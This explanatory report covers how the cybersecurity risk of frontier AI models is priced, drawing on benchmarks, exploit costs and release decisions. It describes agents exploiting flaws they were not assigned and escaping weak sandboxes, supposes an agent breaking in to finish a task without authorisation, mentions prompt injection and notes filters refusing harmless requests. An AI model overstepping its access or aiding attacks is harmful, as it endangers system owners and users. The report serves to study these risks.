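# How the security risk of frontier AI models is priced and how it shapes their release

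## What it means to price a model's security risk

Pricing the security risk of an AI model means putting a value on the harm the model could cause through computer systems and weighing it against what the model is worth to its users. The question mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sell access to them. Much of what customers pay for is the ability to write, repair and operate software. The same ability lets a model find and exploit weaknesses in other people's software. The question became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a handpicked group of companies because of its hacking ability, as Axios reported in *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

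### Models, tools, harnesses and agents

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It can write a command that would delete a file, but something else has to run the command. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, distinguishes the model from the software that runs its commands. Tool use is a model's ability to act through software, for example by running commands, browsing or calling other programs. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. It gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the model's requests, feeds back the results, keeps a memory of earlier steps and decides when to stop or try again. A model and its harness together form an agent, which works towards a goal over many steps and reacts to what its tools return.

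Suppose a shop owner asks an agent why the checkout page is slow. The model outputs a request for the server's records, and the harness fetches them. The model then processes the records, flags the payment step as a possible cause and outputs a request for a test purchase. This loop continues until the agent finds the cause or stops without finding it.

Many engineers say "scaffold" where others say "harness". The choice of harness affects a model's risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that outside testers have reportedly used better scaffolding to draw more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. An estimate of a model's risk is therefore an estimate for the model together with whatever software people later build around it.

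### From a flaw to a break-in

For example, a dental clinic might let patients book appointments on a website, using software that a small company wrote and maintains for thousands of clinics. Like all software, it has bugs, which are mistakes in the code. One bug makes the calendar show 29 February in the wrong years. This annoys patients, but nobody can use it to do harm.

A worse flaw is that the page displaying a booking does not check who is asking, so a stranger can look at other patients' appointments. This flaw is a vulnerability, which NIST's *Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines as a weakness in code "that could be exploited by an attacker". The vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the booking company does not know about it and so has no fix, because the company has had zero days to prepare. It stops being a zero-day once the company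 publishes a fix, but it stays dangerous at every clinic that has not installed the update.

An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control, in this case a small program that collects every patient's booking. The thief who runs it gets names, times and perhaps a receptionist's login that someone typed into a booking note. If a second vulnerability lets a receptionist's account take on an administrator's powers, the thief can control the whole system with an exploit chain, which is code that uses both vulnerabilities together.

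Real cases follow the same steps. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that entered FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in 2003. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Even then, the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. In a more serious case, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview chained several vulnerabilities in the core of Linux, the system that runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

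Most flaws never become working exploits. In an earlier project, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search the Firefox browser and sent 112 reports to its makers. Carlini and colleagues say every report described a real bug. But in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a paper on the economics of software flaws, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out that only 22 counted as vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. Several hundred attempts to turn flaws into exploits produced two crude ones, which worked only in a test browser with security features removed. Pesoli and colleagues object to calling all of these "bugs" in public debate, because a suspected flaw and a working exploit chain have different buyers and very different values.

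The later steps are also where the newer model pulled ahead. When Anthropic repeated the exploit-writing experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into parts of an exploit and join them into complete attacks worried them more than its talent for finding vulnerabilities.

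### The same work for defence and attack

A capability is dual-use if it serves defence and attack equally well. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who plans to break into a system that runs it.

Suppose an employee of the booking company asks an agent to find a vulnerability in the company's software and prove that it is real. The agent reads the code, guesses where a check might be missing, tests the guess on a private copy of the program and writes a short demonstration. The employee needs the demonstration because without it the company cannot tell a serious weakness from a false alarm. If a thief obtains the same software and makes the same request, the agent does the same work. The employee gives the result to a colleague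 who writes a fix, while the thief uses it to attack a clinic. The two cases differ in whether the user has a right to the system and what the user intends, and a model cannot reliably determine either.

A developer also can't easily train away a model's offensive abilities while keeping its defensive ones. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities, which emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at both repairing vulnerabilities and exploiting them. If that account is right, removing the underlying source of the danger would mean giving up some of the general ability that customers pay for.

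A model that is equally useful to the thief and the booking company may still give one of them an advantage. The company has to test its fix and persuade thousands of clinics to install it, while the thief needs only one clinic that hasn't installed it yet. But the company can search its code for flaws before selling it, when no thief has a copy. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

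### Misuse and unauthorised action

In every case so far, a person intended the harm. Bengio and colleagues call this malicious use and distinguish it from malfunction, where a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. The malfunction that matters most for security is an agent taking actions that nobody authorised. For example, the booking company might tell an agent to update a clinic's system overnight. If the agent lacked the password, it might find a vulnerability and use it to get in so that it could finish the job. It would be using the same skills as the thief, although nobody intended any harm. Researchers use the term misalignment for a tendency to act against human intentions in this way.

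The two routes need different precautions. Checking customers' identities may keep the thief out, but it does nothing about an agent that oversteps while working for an honest customer. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, illustrate the difference. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has filters that block dangerous requests, while Mythos, which is for approved users, has some of those filters lifted. Lifting a filter changes what users can get from the model but leaves the model's own inclinations roughly the same. Anthropic tested Mythos for misaligned behaviour, found a low level, and expected a similar level in Fable because the model was the same.

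Some cases are harder to classify. In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or document so that an agent reading it starts working for the outsider. The customer is honest and did not authorise the result, but the outsider did intend it, so it makes more sense to count it as misuse, even though the outsider is not one of the developer's customers.

### Four meanings of "price"

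People who say that AI has made hacking cheap, or that a model is too costly to release, may be talking about any of four quantities.

One measure of a model's security risk is what an attack costs the attacker. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that ordinary organisations have long owed much of their safety to the scarcity of skilled hackers. An attempt that costs *c* and has probability *p* of bringing in *G* pays on average when *p* × *G* is greater than *c*. Suppose a clinic's records are worth $2,000 to a thief (all the clinic figures are invented). An attack that takes a week of an expert's time, at $5,000, would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. An automated attempt at $5 pays if it works more than once in 400 tries, so an agent can be profitable even if it nearly always fails. The cost of producing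 an attack is different from the market price of an exploit, which, as Pesoli and colleagues stress, depends on scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and what else the buyer could use.

The expected loss to victims is a separate quantity, the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it does, added up over everyone exposed. If a break-in costs a clinic $200,000 and the yearly chance is 2%, the expected loss is $4,000 a year. The thief's $2,000 gain is almost no help in estimating it. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, while warning that the figure is hard to estimate. A decision about releasing a model should depend on the marginal risk rather than that total. The marginal risk is the expected harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. If a new model raised the yearly chance from 2% to 3% at 10,000 clinics, it would add $20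 million a year in expected losses.

Customers pay a list price, which developers quote in US dollars per million tokens (word pieces) that the model reads or writes. Anthropic charged $25 for reading and $125 for writing with Mythos Preview, and $10 and $50 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two months later. In November 2026 it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). A job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would have cost $75 with Mythos Preview and $24 with Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

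Finally, protection costs the developer money, both to build and test filters and review accounts and in lost sales. Legitimate users face refusals, delays and weaker answers. At launch, Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests.

These quantities need not move together. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, the list price of Mythos fell by a fifth while its score on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench rose from 61.7% to 76.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so buyers got more hacking ability for less money. But a criminal whom the filters keep stopping may face a higher attack cost than before, despite the lower list price. A criminal using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, pays no list price. Expected loss can fall even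 as attacks get cheaper, if defenders use the same models to repair their software first. And a strict filter can burden honest users while preventing very little, if attackers have an equally good model elsewhere.

### Losses that fall on other people

When a thief buys access to a model and uses it to rob a clinic, the clinic and its patients bear the loss, though they took no part in the sale. Economists call such a cost an externality. The developer sets its price based on its own costs, its competitors and what buyers will pay, none of which reflects the clinic's loss. It takes that loss into account only if it chooses to or if something forces it to, such as a lawsuit, a regulation or damage to its reputation.

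In the earlier example, the model adds $20 million a year to the clinics' expected losses. If a $5 million filter would prevent half of that, it would save $10 million overall. But if only a tenth of the losses comes back to the developer through lawsuits and lost customers, the developer would spend $5 million to save itself $1 million. A company that looked only at its own accounts would leave the filter out.

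Well-meant use can also create work for others. Volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software, and someone has to check each report of a possible vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues estimate, as an illustration, that checking the 112 Firefox reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 in expert time, assuming each takes half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. In many open-source projects, volunteers do this work unpaid on evenings and weekends. Anthropic has chosen to cover part of the cost by hiring contractors to check reports before sending them and donating $4 million to open-source security organisations.

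Benefits spill over in the same way. Someone who uses a model to repair a widely shared program protects everyone who runs it but cannot charge them for that protection, so a developer that withholds a model may also impose a loss on strangers. The list price does not reflect these harms or benefits to others. Anthropic charged the same for Fable 5 with its filters as for Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted, and dealt with the difference in danger by limiting who could buy.

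## How tools turn coding skill into the ability to attack

Programmers rarely get fifty lines of code right the first time. They run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. People who write exploits have always worked this way too. A language model without tools can only produce a first draft, but an agent can run its code and correct it in the same way.

### Acting, reading the result and trying again

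Suppose the thief in the dental clinic example asks a model without tools to write a program that collects other patients' bookings. The model has to guess the address of the booking page, the format of the booking numbers and the form of the server's replies. If any guess is wrong, the program does nothing, and the model gets no feedback on which one it was. An agent with the same knowledge sends a single request first. The server rejects it with a message that booking numbers have eight digits, so the agent uses eight digits in its next request.

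*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits, describes an attack by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent started with five lines of code that crashed a developers' test version of V8 but produced only a harmless error in the ordinary version. It confirmed this difference, traced the fault to its cause and wrote a variant that made the ordinary version leak memory. It then tried to read a protected file directly. When that failed, it used the leak to gain more control until it could run its own code. The researchers had switched off several of the browser's defences, and GPT-5.4 no longer succeeded when they switched them back on.

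Feedback can also lead an agent to exploit a different vulnerability from the one it was assigned. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured the protected file on 226 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, but used a different vulnerability in 69 of those. Wang and colleagues read transcripts from several models and found that the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. In a few cases, it judged the assigned flaw hopeless and looked for new ones.

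Agents tend to do worse where feedback is poor. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, provides very little information after a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded on 12 of 193 kernel tasks, compared with 107 of 520 tasks on ordinary programs. Poor feedback only partly explains this gap, since kernel attacks also often depend on timing that an attacker can't control, and the gap was much smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 22 of the 193 kernel tasks and 71 of the 520 others.

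### More time, more attempts and a better harness

More time should help an agent that can correct its mistakes, and it does help strong models. Wang and colleagues normally stopped each attempt after two hours. When they allowed six, Claude Opus 4.6 produced nearly all of its 15 or so exploits in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still producing new ones well after two hours and hadn't levelled off. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen something similar on simulated networks. Its *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The researchers saw no plateau. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power used in an attempt, which means that each doubling of computing power added roughly the same amount of progress.

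Running an agent again from scratch helps because its results vary between runs. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications containing 110 vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the vulnerabilities in an average run and 28.2% across three runs. If the runs had been independent and every vulnerability equally hard to find, three runs should have found about 41%, so different runs probably miss many of the same vulnerabilities. Different models fail on different tasks, though. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks with the assigned vulnerability in two-hour runs, while all the models together solved 239, counting the six-hour runs.

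The harness matters too, though perhaps less than one might expect. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine models 41 known V8 vulnerabilities with the engine's defences switched on. Each model had up to 300 turns in the same simple harness, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. GPT-5.5 gained partial control inside V8's walled-off memory on 13 vulnerabilities. In Codex, OpenAI's own harness, it did so on 20, at an average cost of $10 per attempt instead of $51. It also once ran code of its own choosing, which it had never done in the simple harness. Extra prompting from the harness raised GPT-5.5's count to 22 but cut the count for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8, with far more of Gemini's runs ending in technical errors. Mythos Preview, in the simple harness, ran its own code on 18 of the 41, far more than GPT-5.5 did in any harness.

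### Why a small gain can look like a leap

Breaking into a company usually takes many steps, and each one depends on those before it. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections, to measure how far an agent can get. The attacker starts without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

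If an agent must get all 32 steps of an attack right, with one try at each and a probability *p* of success per step, its chance of finishing is *p*³². That chance is 19.4% at 95% reliability per step and 72.5% at 99%. Raising the reliability of each step by four percentage points nearly quadruples the number of completed attacks, which would look like a new ability to someone who counted only completions.

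Retries greatly increase the agent's chance of finishing. If it can tell that a step has failed and try again, its chance of completing that step within *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, and its chance of completing all 32 steps is that figure to the 32nd power.

| Chance of success on each try | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 72.5% | 97% |
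| 95% | 19.4% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72.5% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An agent that fails one try in five would almost never finish without retries. With three tries per step, it would finish about three times in four. Noticing and repairing errors can therefore matter more than avoiding them. But the table's figures hold only if each try is independent and equally likely to succeed. Retrying doesn't help with a step the agent can't do, and on a real network a failed try may set off an alarm that ends the attack.

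The real results fit this picture only roughly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. If all the steps were equally hard, an average of 16 would mean that Opus 4.6 completed each step about 95% of the time, after any retries, and should finish about one run in five. Finishing none out of ten could be bad luck, but it would also make sense if the attack has a few hard steps that Opus 4.6 could not get past. In that case, some of the improvement came from Mythos Preview being able to do particular things that the older model couldn't.

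### Is the ability to attack a by-product?

If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general progress rather than special training, other developers should end up with similar models whether or not they intend to.

A rival model matched Mythos Preview within a month. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on its 95 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained puzzles at four levels of difficulty where the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. AISI's April report had put Mythos Preview at 73%, so differences of a few points mean little. The older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had expected a rival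 to take another six to 18 months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

AISI took this as a sign that the ability is a by-product of general progress. The inference is weaker than it looks, because two companies that had both trained their models for security work would also have ended up with similar scores. The pace of progress is somewhat better evidence. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. As of February 2026, that time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general, using results from METR, a research non-profit. If hacking ability is a by-product of general progress, the two rates should be similar.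 However, both trends depend on a small number of models, and AISI's tasks have since become too easy to measure the best models well. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, every time.

OpenAI has come closest to a direct test, though that wasn't its purpose. It trained its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, further in security work to make GPT-5.6-Cyber. In OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the specialised model did better than the general one on ExploitGym and at finding unknown vulnerabilities in current software. It did worse on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with reporting them, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports. The general model also did best on ExploitBench within the standard 300 turns, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length,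 so the lower limit may have cut it off before it could finish.

Even where the specialised model scored higher, skill may not be the only reason. It completed 95% of a set of advanced security requests that Sol nearly always refused, even with Sol's external filters off, and a refused task scores zero. Giving up early can also lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6, often because the newer model concluded early on that a vulnerability was impossible to exploit.

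A modest version of the claim that attack ability is a by-product of general coding skill seems well supported. A general model can match or beat a specialised one on a hard test of exploit writing, so a developer can't prevent this ability just by leaving out security training, though such training may still add to it. Outsiders also can't check how much security work a developer's general coding data already contains, and any large collection of programming exercises probably includes a good deal of finding and reproducing bugs.

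### How large the jump was

The research group Epoch AI collected all the public evidence to assess whether Mythos Preview was exceptional. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to write exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

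This seems to conflict with AISI's finding that the two models were about equal. Epoch AI gives two reasons. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several older tests had become so easy that both models scored near the maximum. In AISI's later round, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. These samples are small, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

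Epoch AI thought the practical gain in finding vulnerabilities, as opposed to exploiting them, was unclear. At 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview to check their software, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were searching much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The AI security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

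Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is a useful comparison because several AI scanners had reportedly already checked its code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lies more in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms overall, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by writing the exploit.

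### Scores in late 2026

Tests of hacking ability go out of date quickly. Cybench, a set of 40 competition puzzles, was a standard measure for two years. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that in April 2026 the model solved all 35 of the puzzles Anthropic ran, on every attempt. Developers now mostly cite four harder tests.

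| Test | Task | Conditions | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a complete attack scenario | Many connected phases; no credit for partial success | Mythos 5.2: 76.3%; Opus 5.5: 67.6%; GPT-6 Cyber: 61% |
| CVE Rediscovery | Find known vulnerabilities again, to judge by the name | Models without cybersecurity safeguards | Mythos 5.2: 89.6%; Opus 5.5: 81.3%; Mythos 5.1: 78.3% |
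| ExploitGym | Turn one of 898 known vulnerabilities into a working exploit | Two hours; main defences off | Mythos Preview: 157; GPT-5.5: 120 |
| ExploitBench | Get as far as possible through 16 stages of exploiting one of 41 V8 vulnerabilities | 300 turns; defences on; model sees the official fix | All stages to running own code: Mythos Preview 18, GPT-5.5 none |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026. Of the four tests, CyScenarioBench is probably the closest to a whole attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that tests of single tasks underestimate the danger because they don't show whether a model can combine the tasks and recover from errors it caused. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on it, and Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June. If the tasks have stayed comparable since June, the share of scenarios that Anthropic's best model completes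 doubled in about five months. Scores are harder to compare between companies because, as Anthropic notes, each developer's score comes from a different set of tasks. The 15-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber may therefore not mean much.

The figures for the two exploit tests are from May 2026 and are certainly out of date. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on both than Claude Opus 5. The ExploitGym totals also look too low because some of the 898 vulnerabilities can't lead to a working exploit. The test's developers told Epoch AI that 60–70% of them probably can, which would make Mythos Preview's 157 about 27% of the exploitable vulnerabilities, compared with 17% of the full set.

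A high score can also come from a narrow skill. Anthropic turned its earlier Firefox experiment into a standard test of 250 trials, with up to 50 different crashes as starting points. Mythos Preview nearly always exploited the same two vulnerabilities, whichever crash it started from. When Anthropic removed those two, the model still did better than its predecessors. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct vulnerabilities, while Opus 4.6 used one. Picking the two best vulnerabilities from many candidates is a valuable skill for an attacker, but 200 successful trials could involve only a few distinct flaws.

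### What the tests leave out

The network in The Last Ones had no security staff and none of the usual protective software, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model also started inside the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

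Even automatic defences make a large difference. When Wang and colleagues switched the standard protections back on and repeated the successful ExploitGym tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Weaker models had almost none. Other outside testers found that Mythos Preview could escape from badly configured sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted programs), but it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date one.

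Stealth was another weakness as of mid-2026. Some of the networks that Liu and colleagues built had antivirus software and honeypots, which are decoy services that exist only to reveal intruders. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks that begin after the first break-in. When antivirus software deleted a file that an agent had planted, the agent could alter the file and regain its foothold. But agents repeatedly set off the honeypots and left warnings in the logs. They also spent much of their time on machines with no weakness. In one case they broke into a company's internal wiki but failed to search it properly for passwords, which a human expert would have done almost at once. A watchful defender would have had many chances to stop them. However, none of these agents had any reason to keep quiet, so the tests may measure whether a model is stealthy without being asked more than whether it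 can be stealthy.

Contamination could also make the scores too high. Most tests use vulnerabilities that are already public, and a model's training data may include descriptions of them or even finished exploits. Wang and colleagues had a second AI system read each successful attempt and reject any that copied a known exploit. Irregular's newer test, *FrontierCyber*, goes further by having models attack real phones, databases and networks with their normal defences in place. Nobody plants a vulnerability or tells the model where to look.

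The evidence so far suggests that memorization explains only part of the results. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 attacks against smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. All 12 attacks became public after the models' training data ended. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million. In one ExploitBench task, it built an exploit using a method that Lee had once discussed privately with another specialist. They had dismissed the method as too complicated, and no description of it was public.

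## What an attack costs and what it earns

The $35 million that Mythos Preview took in simulation is income before costs. A thief has to pay for the search, including every run that finds nothing. Several research teams have published what they spent on this work, which gives a rough idea of what a criminal would pay.

### Production cost and market price

The production cost of an exploit is what it takes to make one, and its market price is what a buyer will pay for it. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in the dental booking software and writes an exploit, all for $500. If nobody else knows of the flaw and the exploit works silently at every clinic, a buyer might pay $50,000. If anyone with an agent could find the same flaw in an afternoon, the exploit would fetch little more than the $500 it costs to make another. (These figures are invented.)

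Cheaper production can lower the price of exploits, but only if it also makes them less scarce. For this reason, Pesoli and colleagues do not infer exploit prices from what AI companies spend on finding bugs, and they model production separately.

### The cost of a validated finding

Their model divides the cost of a bug-hunting campaign into five parts. Generation is the cost of running the AI model to produce reports of suspected flaws. Validation covers reproducing each flaw and discarding duplicates and false alarms. Proof of impact means showing what an attacker could do with the flaw. Repair means writing a fix and tests for it. In triage, maintainers rank, review and ship the fixes.

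If a campaign produces *N* reports and a share *s* of them turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities, then

cost per validated finding = (generation cost + validation cost) ÷ (*N* × *s*).

Generation cost is the number of runs multiplied by the token cost per run, plus the cost of the computers needed for testing. Validation cost is *N* multiplied by the hours needed to check each report and the checker's hourly pay. If the model costs *m* per report and a check takes *h* hours at *w* an hour, the formula becomes (*m* + *h* × *w*) ÷ *s*.

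Improving a model's accuracy can reduce the cost of a validated finding more than lowering its price. Suppose the model costs $50 per report, checking each report takes an hour at $150, and one report in five is genuine. Each validated finding then costs $1,000. Making the model free would reduce that to $750, while keeping its price the same and doubling the share of genuine reports to two in five would reduce it to $500.

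Attackers and defenders pay for different work. An attacker needs a working exploit but doesn't need to triage or repair flaws. The attacker's cost per usable flaw therefore includes the exploit work, and the total is divided by the smaller number of flaws that can be exploited. By contrast, engineers at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, generally don't build exploits to find out whether a bug is dangerous, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). They assume that certain kinds of memory error are exploitable with enough effort, and use the time they save to fix more of them.

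### What the OpenBSD campaign cost

Anthropic's best-known cost figure comes from OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on its code about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and the run that found it cost less than $50. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

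The $20,000 that people have quoted as the price of this bug also paid for the other findings. The $50 figure is too low because it covers only the successful run. Nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed, so a buyer who wanted the flaw would have had to pay for the failures too. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" findings to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417 to $833 per finding.

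That average is only the cost per reported finding. Carlini and colleagues don't give the share of OpenBSD findings that proved to be real vulnerabilities or the hours people spent checking them. The findings also differ greatly in value. Someone who needs a flaw as serious as the 27-year-old one might have to run the whole campaign to find it, so $20,000 would be a fair first guess at their cost.

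Model prices have fallen since then. If tokens were the only expense, the same thousand runs would cost less than $6,400 at Mythos 5.2's November 2026 price, or at most $133 to $267 per finding. A newer model might also need fewer runs.

### What the Firefox campaign cost

The earlier Firefox search with Claude Opus 4.6 better shows how much checking is needed. Its 112 reports contained 22 vulnerabilities, so Mozilla had to check about five reports for each vulnerability and eight for each high-severity one. Pesoli and colleagues assumed that running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, since Anthropic's account of the campaign doesn't include a figure, and added their estimate of the cost of checking.

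| | Whole campaign | Per vulnerability (22) | Per high-severity vulnerability (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $5,000–$20,000 | $227–$909 | $357–$1,429 |
| Expert checking | $5,600–$56,000 | $255–$2,545 | $400–$4,000 |
| Both | $10,600–$76,000 | $482–$3,455 | $757–$5,429 |

The checking costs about as much as the model at the low end and nearly three times as much at the high end. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and they probably overstate the work of confirming that the crashes were real. An automatic tool that detects memory errors had already done that, so experts mainly had to judge how much each crash mattered.

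The 90 reports that weren't vulnerabilities were also useful. Mozilla fixed more than 100 of the bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

The cost also depends on who checks the bugs. Anthropic validated the first few Firefox bugs itself, with three researchers confirming the first one. Mozilla then invited Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might not have security implications. This moved much of the validation cost from Anthropic to Mozilla.

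Mozilla later cut this cost by building a harness that runs a test for each suspected bug and drops those it can't reproduce. Using Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150, and it rated 180 of them high severity. Each bug still needed a careful fix. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

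### What a working exploit costs

Finding a vulnerability usually costs less than exploiting it. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on the attempts that produced Opus 4.6's two crude Firefox exploits, and judged that finding a vulnerability had cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when this experiment was repeated, which suggests a much lower cost per success. If it used as many attempts and tokens as Opus 4.6, at five times the price per token, each success cost about $110. However, the model tended to return to the same few flaws, and a thief gains nothing from making the same exploit twice, so each distinct exploit must have cost far more.

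Carlini and colleagues give costs for two harder exploits, both built from Linux kernel flaws that the maintainers had already fixed. Each gives an ordinary user complete control of an unpatched machine. One took half a day and cost less than $1,000, and the other took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. A skilled researcher would historically have needed days to weeks. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for experts, two weeks of work would cost $8,000 to $20,000.

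The researchers gave the model 100 known vulnerabilities. It chose 40 as promising and succeeded on more than half of them. The researchers picked these two exploits from the successes to write about, so they are not average cases. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, counting the failures would make the cost per exploit up to twice as high. Both exploits also need a permission that most well-secured machines don't give to ordinary users.

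Sometimes no realistic budget buys a working exploit. Mythos Preview found several Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them, even after several thousand scans. If each scan cost as much as an OpenBSD run, the total was tens of thousands of dollars.

### Measuring theft in dollars

Most exploits are hard to value because their worth depends on who uses them and against whom. Exploits of smart contracts are an exception, because the contracts directly hold money that an exploit can take. Researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood at a given moment, run the attack on the copy and count the proceeds without touching anyone's funds.

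Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this method in SCONE-bench, which they published in December 2025. It contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets a contract's code and an hour to find a flaw and write a program that makes a profit from it. Ten models, with eight tries each, together succeeded on 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulation.

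The models' training data may have included descriptions of many of these attacks, so the researchers also separately examined the contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of these, just over half, and took up to $4.6 million.

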